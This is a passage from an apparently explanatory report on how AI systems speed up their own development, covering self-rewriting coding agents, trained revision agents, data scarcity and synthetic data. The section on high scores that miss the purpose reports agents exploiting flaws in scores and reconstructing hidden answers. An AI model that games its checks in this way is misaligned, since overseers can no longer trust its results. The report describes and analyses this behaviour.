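DeepMind's Alexander Novikov told VentureBeat that the 23% applied to the kernel's running time and the 1% to the whole process. If the kernel's time fell by 23%, it must have accounted for about 0.01/0.23, or 4.3%, of training time, so even eliminating that time entirely would have saved only 4.3%. A second cut of 23% would save about 0.8% of the original training time and a third about 0.6%, because each cut would apply to a shorter running time.

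To keep reducing training time, the system has to optimise other parts of the software. Twenty kernels that each took 4% of the time would together save about 18% if each ran in 23% less time. But each kernel needs its own evaluator and search, and some parts of training, such as waiting for data from another building, are not kernels. The feedback into AlphaEvolve itself is also weak, because a 1% saving on a 100-day training run delivers the next Gemini only one day earlier.

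Other gains are larger, though nearly all the figures come from the companies that built or used the systems. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that engineers now regularly use the system to design Google's AI chips. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for managing a cache in two days, while an earlier human effort had taken months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. Gemini's training software probably had less waste to remove than Klarna's, which would explain why the same tool helped Klarna so much more.

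The time engineers save may matter more than the chip time. *KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes a similar system at Meta, reports kernels that ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads and took hours to develop instead of weeks. An expert might see that a chip could combine a matrix multiplication with the step after it, but finding the block sizes that make the best use of the chip's fast memory then takes a lot of trial and error. The system automates this search.

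### Agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar search to the harness. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a frozen model and the code around it. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and has it modify its own code. It then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it succeeds. Since changing an agent's code is itself a programming task, an agent that gets better at the test tasks should also get better at changing itself. However, a fixed procedure written by people still analyses failures and determines what the agent works on. The Hyperagents system of Zhang and colleagues makes that procedure part of the program the agent can edit.

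The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents both favour agents with high scores when choosing which one to modify. In Hyperagents, an agent becomes less likely to be chosen as it produces more working descendants, which gives less explored versions a chance. Zhang and colleagues ran Hyperagents five times for 80 rounds on Polyglot, a programming benchmark, and compared it with the Darwin Gödel Machine's published results. On the full benchmark, most of which was not used in the search, the Darwin Gödel Machine had improved from 14.2% to 30.7%, and Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%. Hyperagents can edit its own improvement procedure, but this brought no clear advantage in programming, the task for which people had designed the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure.

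It helped more on two other tasks. In one, the agent had to predict whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In the other, the agent wrote a reward function, a formula for scoring behaviour, to train a simulated four-legged robot. The scores below are medians of five runs on tasks not used in the search.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
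| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the improvement procedure frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates how much the agent learned about judging papers. The initial agent scored zero because it gave answers in the wrong format. Accuracy figures in the agent's notes imply that the conferences had accepted about half of the papers, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The difference between Hyperagents and the hand-customised system was not statistically significant. The result is still useful because Hyperagents reached that level without anyone adapting it to the new tasks.

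One robot result suggests that the agents learned something general. During the search they wrote rewards for walking forward, but in the final test they had to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that taught the robot to jump, while the customised system often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall.

The agent's notes give an idea of how it improved. In one entry, it recorded that version 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, while version 64 was more balanced. A later change overcorrected, and the agent accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%. It recorded the mistake, and the next version used explicit thresholds for acceptance.

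The gains level off when the agents move to grading mathematics. After 50 rounds with the improvement procedure held fixed, the initial agent still scored 0.0, while agents with experience of the other two tasks reached 0.630. In a longer test, Zhang and colleagues let the agents keep editing the procedure for 200 rounds, after which experienced agents scored 0.640 and inexperienced ones 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. Experience made improvement faster but did not clearly raise the agents' final scores, much as Qin and colleagues found for agents that kept their conversation and files. The frozen model may limit how far these agents can improve, as it may for agents that rely on notes.

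### Training a model to keep revising

*AREX-2* (2026), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, changes the model instead. Its aim is an agent that makes good use of extra time on a single task. The total improvement is roughly

improvement ≈ r̄ × T*

where T* is the number of rounds that still bring a noticeable gain and r̄ is the average gain in those rounds. An agent that gains 3 points a round but stalls after five rounds improves by 15 points. One that gains only 1 point a round but keeps going for 30 rounds improves by 30.

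Developers usually train agents on successful solutions, which show what a good answer looks like but not how to improve a bad one. For AREX-2, a teacher model turned software repositories and programming-contest problems into tasks with a graded score, such as the share of hidden tests a program passes. A teacher agent then worked on each task for hours. The developers kept a whole run if its final score was high and the agent had followed the rules, even if many attempts had failed. During training, the failed attempts stayed in the context, but the loss counted only the steps that made progress, so the model learned how to respond to a failure without learning to imitate it.

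The trained model, which has 27 billion weights, had five hours for each of 188 open-ended programming problems. Its average best score was 54.4 after one hour, 65.9 after two and 70.7 after five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, reached 44.7 after two hours and then stopped improving.

*AREX-2* also reports that its agent won medals in 81.8% of a set of machine-learning competitions, compared with 72.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent had help from "skills", short documents about machine-learning methods and topics related to the task.

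| Model | Skills | Rounds | Medals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | None | Standard | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | General | Standard | 41.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | General and task-specific | More | 68.2 |
| AREX-2 | General and task-specific | Standard | 75.8 |
| AREX-2 | General and task-specific | More | 81.8 |

Task-specific skill documents and extra rounds added 39.4 points before any change to the weights, and training added 13.6 under the same conditions. About three-quarters of the total improvement therefore came without training. The results don't separate the effect of the skills from that of the extra rounds, or show what training would achieve without skills.

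AREX-2 also did better at online research than its predecessors, although its research data had not changed. Its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test that requires finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 64.8% with an average of 47 model calls per question to 84.0% with 143, without feedback on whether its answers were right. *AREX-2* treats this as evidence that the habit of revising carries over from programming. But the earlier models, with 4 billion and 122 billion weights, started from different base models, and a better base could account for some of the gain. A fairer comparison would train Qwen3.8-27B on the old data alone.

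AREX-2 does not recursively improve itself, because its results on one task do not change its weights for the next. Its developers suggest that the model could next be trained on its own runs.

### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its own work are the most detailed available for any leading laboratory. *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test that the company repeats for every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

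Under Amdahl's law, a total speed-up of 52 times is possible only if the parts that Claude could not speed up took less than 1/52, or about 2%, of the original running time. Production software that engineers have tuned for years is unlikely to contain that much removable waste. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up. The comparison between models is more informative because they all worked on the same task.

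Outside such tests, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

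In a simple model of research, an eightfold increase in code could raise output only about twofold. Suppose output is proportional to codeᵃ × other work¹⁻ᵃ, where a measures the importance of code. If the amount of code increases eightfold and nothing else changes, output increases by a factor of 8ᵃ, which is 2.8 for a = ½ and 2 for a = ⅓. If the new code is twice as long for the same function, these factors fall to 2 and 1.6.

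Staff surveys don't settle how much AI speeds up research. In March 2026, 130 research staff gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) concluded that another staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR also objected that research could speed up substantially well before AI automated all of it.

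In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did not work fully autonomously in any area. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic calculated the index from internal records, including Slack messages. The index is a prototype and, like the share of code that Claude writes, is weak evidence of how soon better models will arrive.

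Choosing what to work on remains harder for Claude than carrying it out. Anthropic examined 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour and asked its models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which judged the suggestions and could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude might therefore be useful when a project is stuck, but a laboratory that always followed its advice would often give up a better idea.

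Anthropic has also given Claude agents a whole research problem. In an experiment that it published in April 2026, they had to find out how a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Researchers measure success by how much of the gap between two reference scores a method closes:

gap recovered = (score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the weak supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, recovering 23% of the gap means a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% means 79.4%. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97% in a total of 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and how to score it. The method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic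 uses in its products.

### High scores that miss the purpose

Many of these successes support the idea that engineering is the easiest obstacle for AI to overcome, because a computer can check code. The idea holds best when the check covers everything that matters. For example, AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's chips. Engineers could verify that the smaller circuit still worked, so it didn't matter how AlphaEvolve had found it.

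Speed is harder to check than correctness. Suppose a search produces 1,000 versions of a kernel that are all equally fast, and each timing has a random error of about 2%. The version with the best time will look about 6.5% faster than the others because of random error alone, and a program that selects by score will choose it. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) deals with this by repeating the measurements and discarding outliers. Averaging 100 independent timings of each version would reduce the false gain to about 0.65%. But repetition doesn't help if the measurement method itself favours one version. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* timed each of its kernels 2,000 times and still found that the speed-ups changed under other evaluation methods.

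An agent can also raise its score in ways that defeat the purpose of the task. AREX-2's training data excludes runs that broke the rules, for instance by reconstructing the hidden answers, because a model trained on such runs would learn to do the same. Zhang and colleagues kept the final test tasks away from their agents, but note that an agent can still exploit flaws in the scores it sees during the search.

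Writing a good evaluator can take much longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts who used AlphaEvolve to automate the search for mathematical solutions still spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring methods that led to valid ones. They discovered many of these constraints only when they ran experiments.

Code that trains models should produce a better model at an acceptable cost, but quick tests measure only part of that. A faster kernel might round numbers differently and destabilise training weeks later, and some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together. Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors shows the same problem in research, since the agents nearly reached the maximum score with a method that did not transfer well to larger models. Engineering is therefore the easiest obstacle to overcome when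 a quick test can fully measure whether the code meets its goal. When only a full training run can measure that, code is not much easier to check than a research idea, even though it can be run.

People can instead judge what the tests miss, but this is slow. Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of it. If review used to take 10% of the time, Amdahl's law limits the total speed-up to 10 times, even if all the other work becomes instantaneous. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai.

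## The supply of human data and how efficiently models use it

Faster training software lets a developer process the same text at lower cost, but it doesn't change what the text can teach. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which a developer can be short of data:

- Quantity means more of the same. A model that learns from encyclopedia articles may need more articles like them.
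- Quality means better examples of skills that the data already covers. An expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems teach more than a student's rough attempts.
- Coverage means skills that are missing from the data. A model may have read thousands of finished financial spreadsheets without ever seeing how an analyst builds one.

Compute can partly make up for having too little data, because a model can train on the same text more than once. It helps much less when the data leaves out information the model needs. For example, training repeatedly on an analyst's finished spreadsheets won't show the model which assumptions the analyst tried and rejected.

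### How much text people have written

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the best-known estimate of the supply of public human text, and revised it in 2024. They put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index holds roughly

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

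All three numbers are uncertain, so they used ranges and got a median of 510 trillion tokens. Much of that text is of little use, and filtering experiments suggested that a developer could train on only 10–40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. They then multiplied the result by three to five, because a model can usefully train on the same text more than once. For example, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and tripling it gives 306 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised work, puts the stock at about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

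The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens in just under four years, which is why the median forecast for using it up was 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The date also depends on how developers split their compute between model size and training data. About 20 tokens per weight gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on more text takes less compute to run afterwards. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was trained on more than 200 tokens per weight. If developers generally used 5 times the optimal ratio, the stock would last until 2027, and at 100 times it would have run out in 2025.

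In an earlier version of the forecast, Villalobos and colleagues wrongly predicted in 2022 that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. They assumed that about half of it had to come from books, scientific papers and similar sources, which limited the supply to about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could teach a model as well as those sources, and that training on the same text a few times did little harm. The expected date moved to 2028, mostly because of these findings.

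Training sets have kept growing. Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024. In 2025 Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3, matching 2.4-fold growth, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for one of its Llama 4 models. The 2025 totals include more than human text, since Qwen3's data included text written by other models and Llama 4's included images. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell how close the largest runs have come to the limit. They may be closer than the 300 trillion figure suggests, because it already allows for repeated use of the same text, and only about 100 trillion of those tokens are distinct.

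Forethought thinks that limits on the quantity and quality of data have already somewhat reduced the gains from larger pretraining runs, and that RL made up for this in 2025. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and private messages each hold about a quadrillion tokens, yet adding them would delay the shortage of training text by only about a year and a half and would damage privacy. Paying people to write is even less promising. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

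### What repeated text is worth

A scaling law shows how far repetition can stretch a limited supply. The usual formula, from DeepMind in 2022, predicts a model's loss from its number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. The formula assumes that every token is new. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what happens when some tokens are not. They replaced D with an effective amount of data:

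D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. The constant R*, estimated at about 15, controls how quickly repeats lose their value. Four passes mean three repeats, so the text is worth 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) = 3.7 passes of fresh text. Forty passes are worth 14.9, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16.

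One direct comparison supports the optimistic part of this result. A model with 8.7 billion weights trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens. The formula is less reliable for heavy repetition, because it implies that an extra pass can never do harm. In practice, a model trained on the same text too many times begins to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs but expected that better training settings could prevent it.

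Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept the original formula, counted repeated tokens in full and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

P × R × N/U,

where P is another fitted constant. It grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the text. They tested a more detailed version of this law by giving it and two older ones the same 500 million tokens and the same compute, and then training the model that each law predicted would do best. The measure in the table is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

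| Law | Weights | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2022 | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Under the simple penalty, a larger model could do better here because R × N/U falls from 12.6 for the smallest model to 8.8 for the largest. The largest model is three times the size, but seven fewer repeats more than make up for that.

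Repeats also seem to lose their value sooner than the 2023 formula suggests. With R* at 15, the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one after about 25 passes. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text and found that models reached this point after

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes.

That is between five and six passes at 20 tokens per weight and about ten at 300. A second pass was still worth 87–102% as much as fresh text. Of the runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended up worse, which the 2023 formula rules out. Models also did much worse when they read one part of the data several times in a row than when the repeats were spread across the run. These experiments used one fixed training recipe, and the models in the main set had at most 361 million weights.

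### Spending compute instead of data

A developer with far more compute than text can change how it trains models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens, put no limit on compute, and looked for the lowest loss they could reach.

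Their first change was to increase weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Weight decay erodes memorised details faster than general patterns, because a pattern that appears throughout the text keeps pushing the weights back up, while the quirks of a single passage do so only when the model sees that passage again. The usual setting is λ = 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that training no longer reinforces then takes about 6,900 steps to halve. The best setting for the largest model tested was λ = 3.2, which reduces this to about 220 steps. With decay this strong, larger models kept improving instead of overfitting.

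They also built ensembles by training several models separately on the same text, each from a different random start, and averaging their predictions. Each model learns somewhat different patterns and makes different mistakes, so averaging cancels out some of the mistakes. Three models of 300 million weights each did better together than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

Kim and colleagues measure the gains by dividing the amount of text a standard recipe would need to reach the same loss by the 200 million tokens they used.

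| Method | Data saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One model of 1.4 billion weights, strong decay | 2.09 times | trained model |
| One model of unlimited size, strong decay | 2.29 times | extrapolated |
| Five models of 1.4 billion weights | 3.75 times | trained models |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 5.17 times | extrapolated |

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every token. Distillation avoids most of that compute. Kim and colleagues had eight 300-million-weight models generate text together, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Even a student distilled from a single teacher of the same size outperformed that teacher.

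The most striking saving comes from mathematics. Kim and colleagues took an existing model with 3 billion weights and trained eight copies on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Combined as an ensemble, the copies averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. However, some of the apparent saving comes from better training settings. Smaller batches and repeated passes had already raised a single copy trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%. The copy trained on 73 billion tokens used the original developers' settings, and similar changes might have improved its score too.

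Work in 2026 has made the method more practical. In earlier recipes, the predicted loss began to rise once the compute budget passed a certain size. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) traced this to settings that researchers had tuned on small runs and then left unchanged. The paper's formula multiplies weight decay by about 1.6 when the number of passes doubles, and by a little over 0.5 when the amount of text doubles. With these adjustments and ensembles, the loss on 100 million tokens kept falling as compute increased, and perplexity ended 14% below the best result of the earlier recipe. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) uses theory and small simulations to reach the compatible conclusion that enlarging one model works better at low budgets and ensembling works better at high ones.

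An open contest called Slowrun has the same aim. Entrants get 100 million tokens and unlimited computing time. *q0* (2026) reports that its own baseline already matches reference models trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold saving. That is larger than any saving Kim and colleagues found when training models from scratch. But the size of a saving depends on how good the comparison models are, and these reference models came from a recipe that was not designed for scarce data.

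Developers can also use compute to create extra training data by having another model rephrase or expand each document. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple rephrasing made training 1.48 times as data-efficient as using the original text alone. Inserting generated explanations into the original documents raised this to 1.8 times.

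All these savings require a great deal of compute. If each of the five 1.4-billion-weight models made sixteen passes over the text, as Kim and colleagues' rule for choosing settings implies, training them took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. One pass over the same text with a model of the standard size for it would take around 11,000 times less. At the same ratio, training on 15 trillion tokens would require more than ten times the compute that Villalobos and colleagues expected for the largest run of 2028. For the foreseeable future, these methods will probably be most useful for small, valuable collections, such as specialist mathematics or the records of one laboratory. They also haven't been tested at anything near commercial scale.

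### Children and language models

Measured in words, people clearly learn from far less data than language models do. A child who hears 15,000 words a day hears about 5.5 million a year, or 66 million by the age of twelve. Recordings made in homes suggest a range of roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, depending on the family. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is about 180,000 times the child's 66 million.

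But Llama 3 also learned things that no twelve-year-old knows, including several programming languages and a good deal of law and medicine. A fairer test is how much language a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Researchers have tested this every year since 2023 in the BabyLM Challenge, whose main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words of text, much of it transcribed speech and children's books. Many of the tests check grammar, for example whether a model gives a higher probability to "the cats sleep" than to "the cats sleeps".

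In the first BabyLM contest, the best entries outperformed some models trained on trillions of words, mainly through a better network design and many passes over the text. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by starting with simple sentences and moving on to harder ones, but this mostly failed to help. In 2024 the organisers found that entries trained with more compute generally did better, and in 2025 they limited most entrants to ten passes. The results suggest that models can learn much of grammar without trillions of words. They provide little evidence about factual knowledge or long chains of reasoning, for which 100 million words may contain too little information.

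The word count also leaves out what a child inherits from hundreds of millions of years of brain evolution. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes at most, so it could not store anything like the contents of a large model. It could still specify a very good learning rule and a useful starting structure. The nearest equivalent in AI is the work of the researchers who designed the network, and nobody counts the data from their failed experiments as part of the model's training.

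Children also see, hear and touch. By a rough estimate, one eye sends the brain a megabyte a second. At that rate, a child awake for twelve hours a day would receive about 63 terabytes through that eye by the age of four, slightly more than the 60 terabytes of text in Llama 3's training set. Most of the visual signal repeats what the eye saw a moment earlier, so the two amounts are not equally informative. Sight also can't be the whole explanation, since children born blind learn to speak. When BabyLM added a track with pictures in 2024, no entry beat the organisers' baseline.

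The ability to act may matter more. A child can drop a cup to see what happens, or ask what a word means and get an answer at once. Children can therefore seek out new data based on what they already know, whereas a model in pretraining gets whatever text the developer has prepared.

Comparisons of individual skills have similar problems. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars. But the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move, and Waymo has to show that its cars can handle events most new drivers will never meet.

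Human learning proves that a learner can manage with much less text, but it doesn't show how to build one. The measured improvements are small compared with the gap. Even if Slowrun's tenfold reduction in data held for the largest models, they would still use 18,000 times as many words as a child.

### Expert demonstrations and records of work

Sample efficiency matters most where each example is expensive. Developers can collect text that people have already made public in bulk, but somebody usually has to pay an expert to produce a demonstration of skilled work. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI's "Project Mercury" paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Data suppliers such as Scale AI have also moved from large crowds of ordinary workers towards people with professional qualifications.

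Finished work is a poor substitute for a demonstration because it leaves out most of the process. A published program rarely includes the designs its author abandoned, and a scientific paper seldom describes the months spent on an idea that failed. AREX-2 learned from runs that included failed attempts, and its developers could generate those runs automatically, but few professions keep comparable records.

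Suppose an expert charges $150 an hour and each demonstration takes ten hours. A million demonstrations would cost $1.5 billion. At 20,000 tokens each, they would contain 20 billion tokens, little more than a thousandth of Llama 3's training text.

Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for compute. The spending figure for data does not separate out payments to human experts. Transformer also mentions guesses that companies use around 20% of their compute to generate data themselves.

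Developers can't always get data quickly, even if they can pay for it. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for AI companies, including environments that train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. He told Transformer that the work depends on specialists in attacking AI systems, and that the supply of good ones is limited. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave the example of TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips. Even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and explained each action, he expects that the recording would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. Developers would then have to work out how to learn from this kind of data before collecting more.

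AI research should be easier to record, because the developers employ the experts. They can save every experiment, ask the researcher why she ran it and see how it turned out. Anthropic has already used such records to compare Claude's suggestions with its researchers' choices. But good judgement about research shows only in the results of whole projects. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers who each finish five projects a year gets 5,000 complete examples a year, and nobody can judge the outcomes of some until much later. A doctoral student can learn a lot from five projects and a good supervisor, but current models would probably need many more than 5,000. The records also go out of date as methods change, and people will have written nothing about a technique that an AI system has just invented.

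## Data a system makes for itself: synthetic text, self-play and checked answers

When human text on a subject runs out or never existed, a model can write its own training data, called synthetic data. But a model can only write what its weights already make likely, so it isn't obvious how it could learn anything from its own output.

Without some outside help, that output teaches it nothing on average. Suppose a model gives answer y with probability p(y) and then trains on the answers it wrote. Each training step raises the logarithm of p(y) for an answer that came up, so the average push on a weight w is

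Σ p(y) × ∂ln p(y)/∂w = Σ ∂p(y)/∂w = 0,

where the sums run over all possible answers. The total is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so some can rise only if others fall. A real batch is a finite sample and still moves the weights a little, but in a random direction. To improve, the model needs information or computation that its plain output lacks.

### Where new information can come from

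A verifier adds information by selecting among answers. If a model proves a theorem in 5 of 100 attempts and a proof checker discards the other 95, training on the remaining five should make the model better at such theorems. The checker uses the rules of logic to identify valid proofs, just as the rules of chess determined which games AlphaZero had won. If all 100 attempts fail, there are no correct proofs to train on.

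A model can also think for longer and then train itself to reach the same answer quickly. Suppose it answers a question with two possible answers correctly 60% of the time. The majority among 11 independent attempts is right about 75% of the time, so it makes a better training target than a single attempt. The extra computing draws out a conclusion that the weights already supported, without adding facts about the world, much as a mathematician derives a theorem from known axioms. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and training on it makes the model worse.

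By interacting with an environment, a system can learn facts that nobody has written down, such as how long a program takes to run or what a website does after a click. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that data from such interaction, in simulations and in the real world, may get developers past the shortage of high-quality text fairly smoothly. That depends on how many useful environments they can build and how well they can score the results.

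Reworded text gets most of its information from human authors. A model might turn a rambling forum thread into clear questions and answers, which makes the facts easier to learn but can introduce errors. The gains that Kim, Kotha and colleagues got from rephrased documents came from this kind of rewording.

### Model collapse

If nothing adds information, repeated training on a model's own output can make the model steadily worse. Researchers call this model collapse, and a bell curve is enough to show it. Start with a curve whose variance is 1 and draw 100 samples from it. Fit a new curve to the samples, draw 100 samples from the new curve, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. The samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance comes out 1% too small on average:

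expected variance after n rounds = 0.99ⁿ

After 100 rounds, the variance averages about 37% of its original value. A typical run ends lower, at about 13%, because a few runs that keep much more of their variance pull up the average. Rare values disappear first. A value at least three of the original standard deviations from the mean turns up about once in 370 samples at the start, but only about once in 1.4 million when the variance has fallen to 37%. In text, the rare values might be an unusual dialect or an obscure fact.

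Shumailov and colleagues, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), saw a similar decline in a small language model. They trained the first version on Wikipedia text and each later version on the output of the one before. Each version predicted real text less well, and the output became repetitive. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original text in every round.

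In those experiments, new data replaced most or all of the old. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues added the new data to the old, and their models did not collapse. The bell curve behaves the same way. If every fit uses all the samples so far, the expected loss of variance in round k is 1/(100k²) instead of 1/100. These losses shrink so fast that the expected variance stays above 98% of its original value, however many rounds follow. The web is more like this second case, because most old pages survive when new ones appear.

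Synthetic data can do harm even when a model avoids collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues from theory that even a small fraction of synthetic data still makes a model worse when the training set becomes very large. Similarly, if one ruler in ten reads 1 cm too long, the average of all the measurements will be 0.1 cm too high, and taking more measurements with the same mix of rulers won't correct it.

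Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) studied how much synthetic text to mix into training data in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third reworded text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Reworded text on its own was no faster than web text. The best share of reworded text settled at around 30%, and using a model with more than about 8 billion weights to generate the text did not necessarily make it better for training.

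Textbook-style text, which a model wrote from a few keywords or an outline, did worse. Training on it alone led to a clearly higher loss than training on web text. A mixture with one-third textbook-style text overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds never did. This fits the idea that rewording passes on what human authors knew, while a textbook written from an outline relies mostly on what the generating model knows. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a model with 237 million weights, whose average score on a set of tasks fell from 33.6 when a quarter of the training text was synthetic to 32.7 when all of it was.

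The five- to tenfold gain probably overstates what a leading developer would see. The web text in the comparison was unfiltered, so rewording may have provided some of the benefit of a good filter. A high share of synthetic text also worked less well for larger models. Kang and colleagues tested only one round, whereas a self-improving system would train each model on text produced by the previous one.

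### A model that sets its own tasks

Self-play avoids some of these problems because a task can have a checkable answer even if a model invented it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, applied the idea to programming. Each of their tasks consists of a program p, an input i and the output o = p(i), with one part hidden. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples. The process starts from a single trivial program that returns its input unchanged, and then runs as follows:

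1. The model reads a few of its earlier tasks and writes a new program and input that should differ from them.
2. Python runs the program twice. The software rejects the task if the program crashes, uses packages that could damage the system, or gives two different outputs. Otherwise the output becomes part of the task.
3. The same model tries to solve the task several times, and Python checks each attempt.
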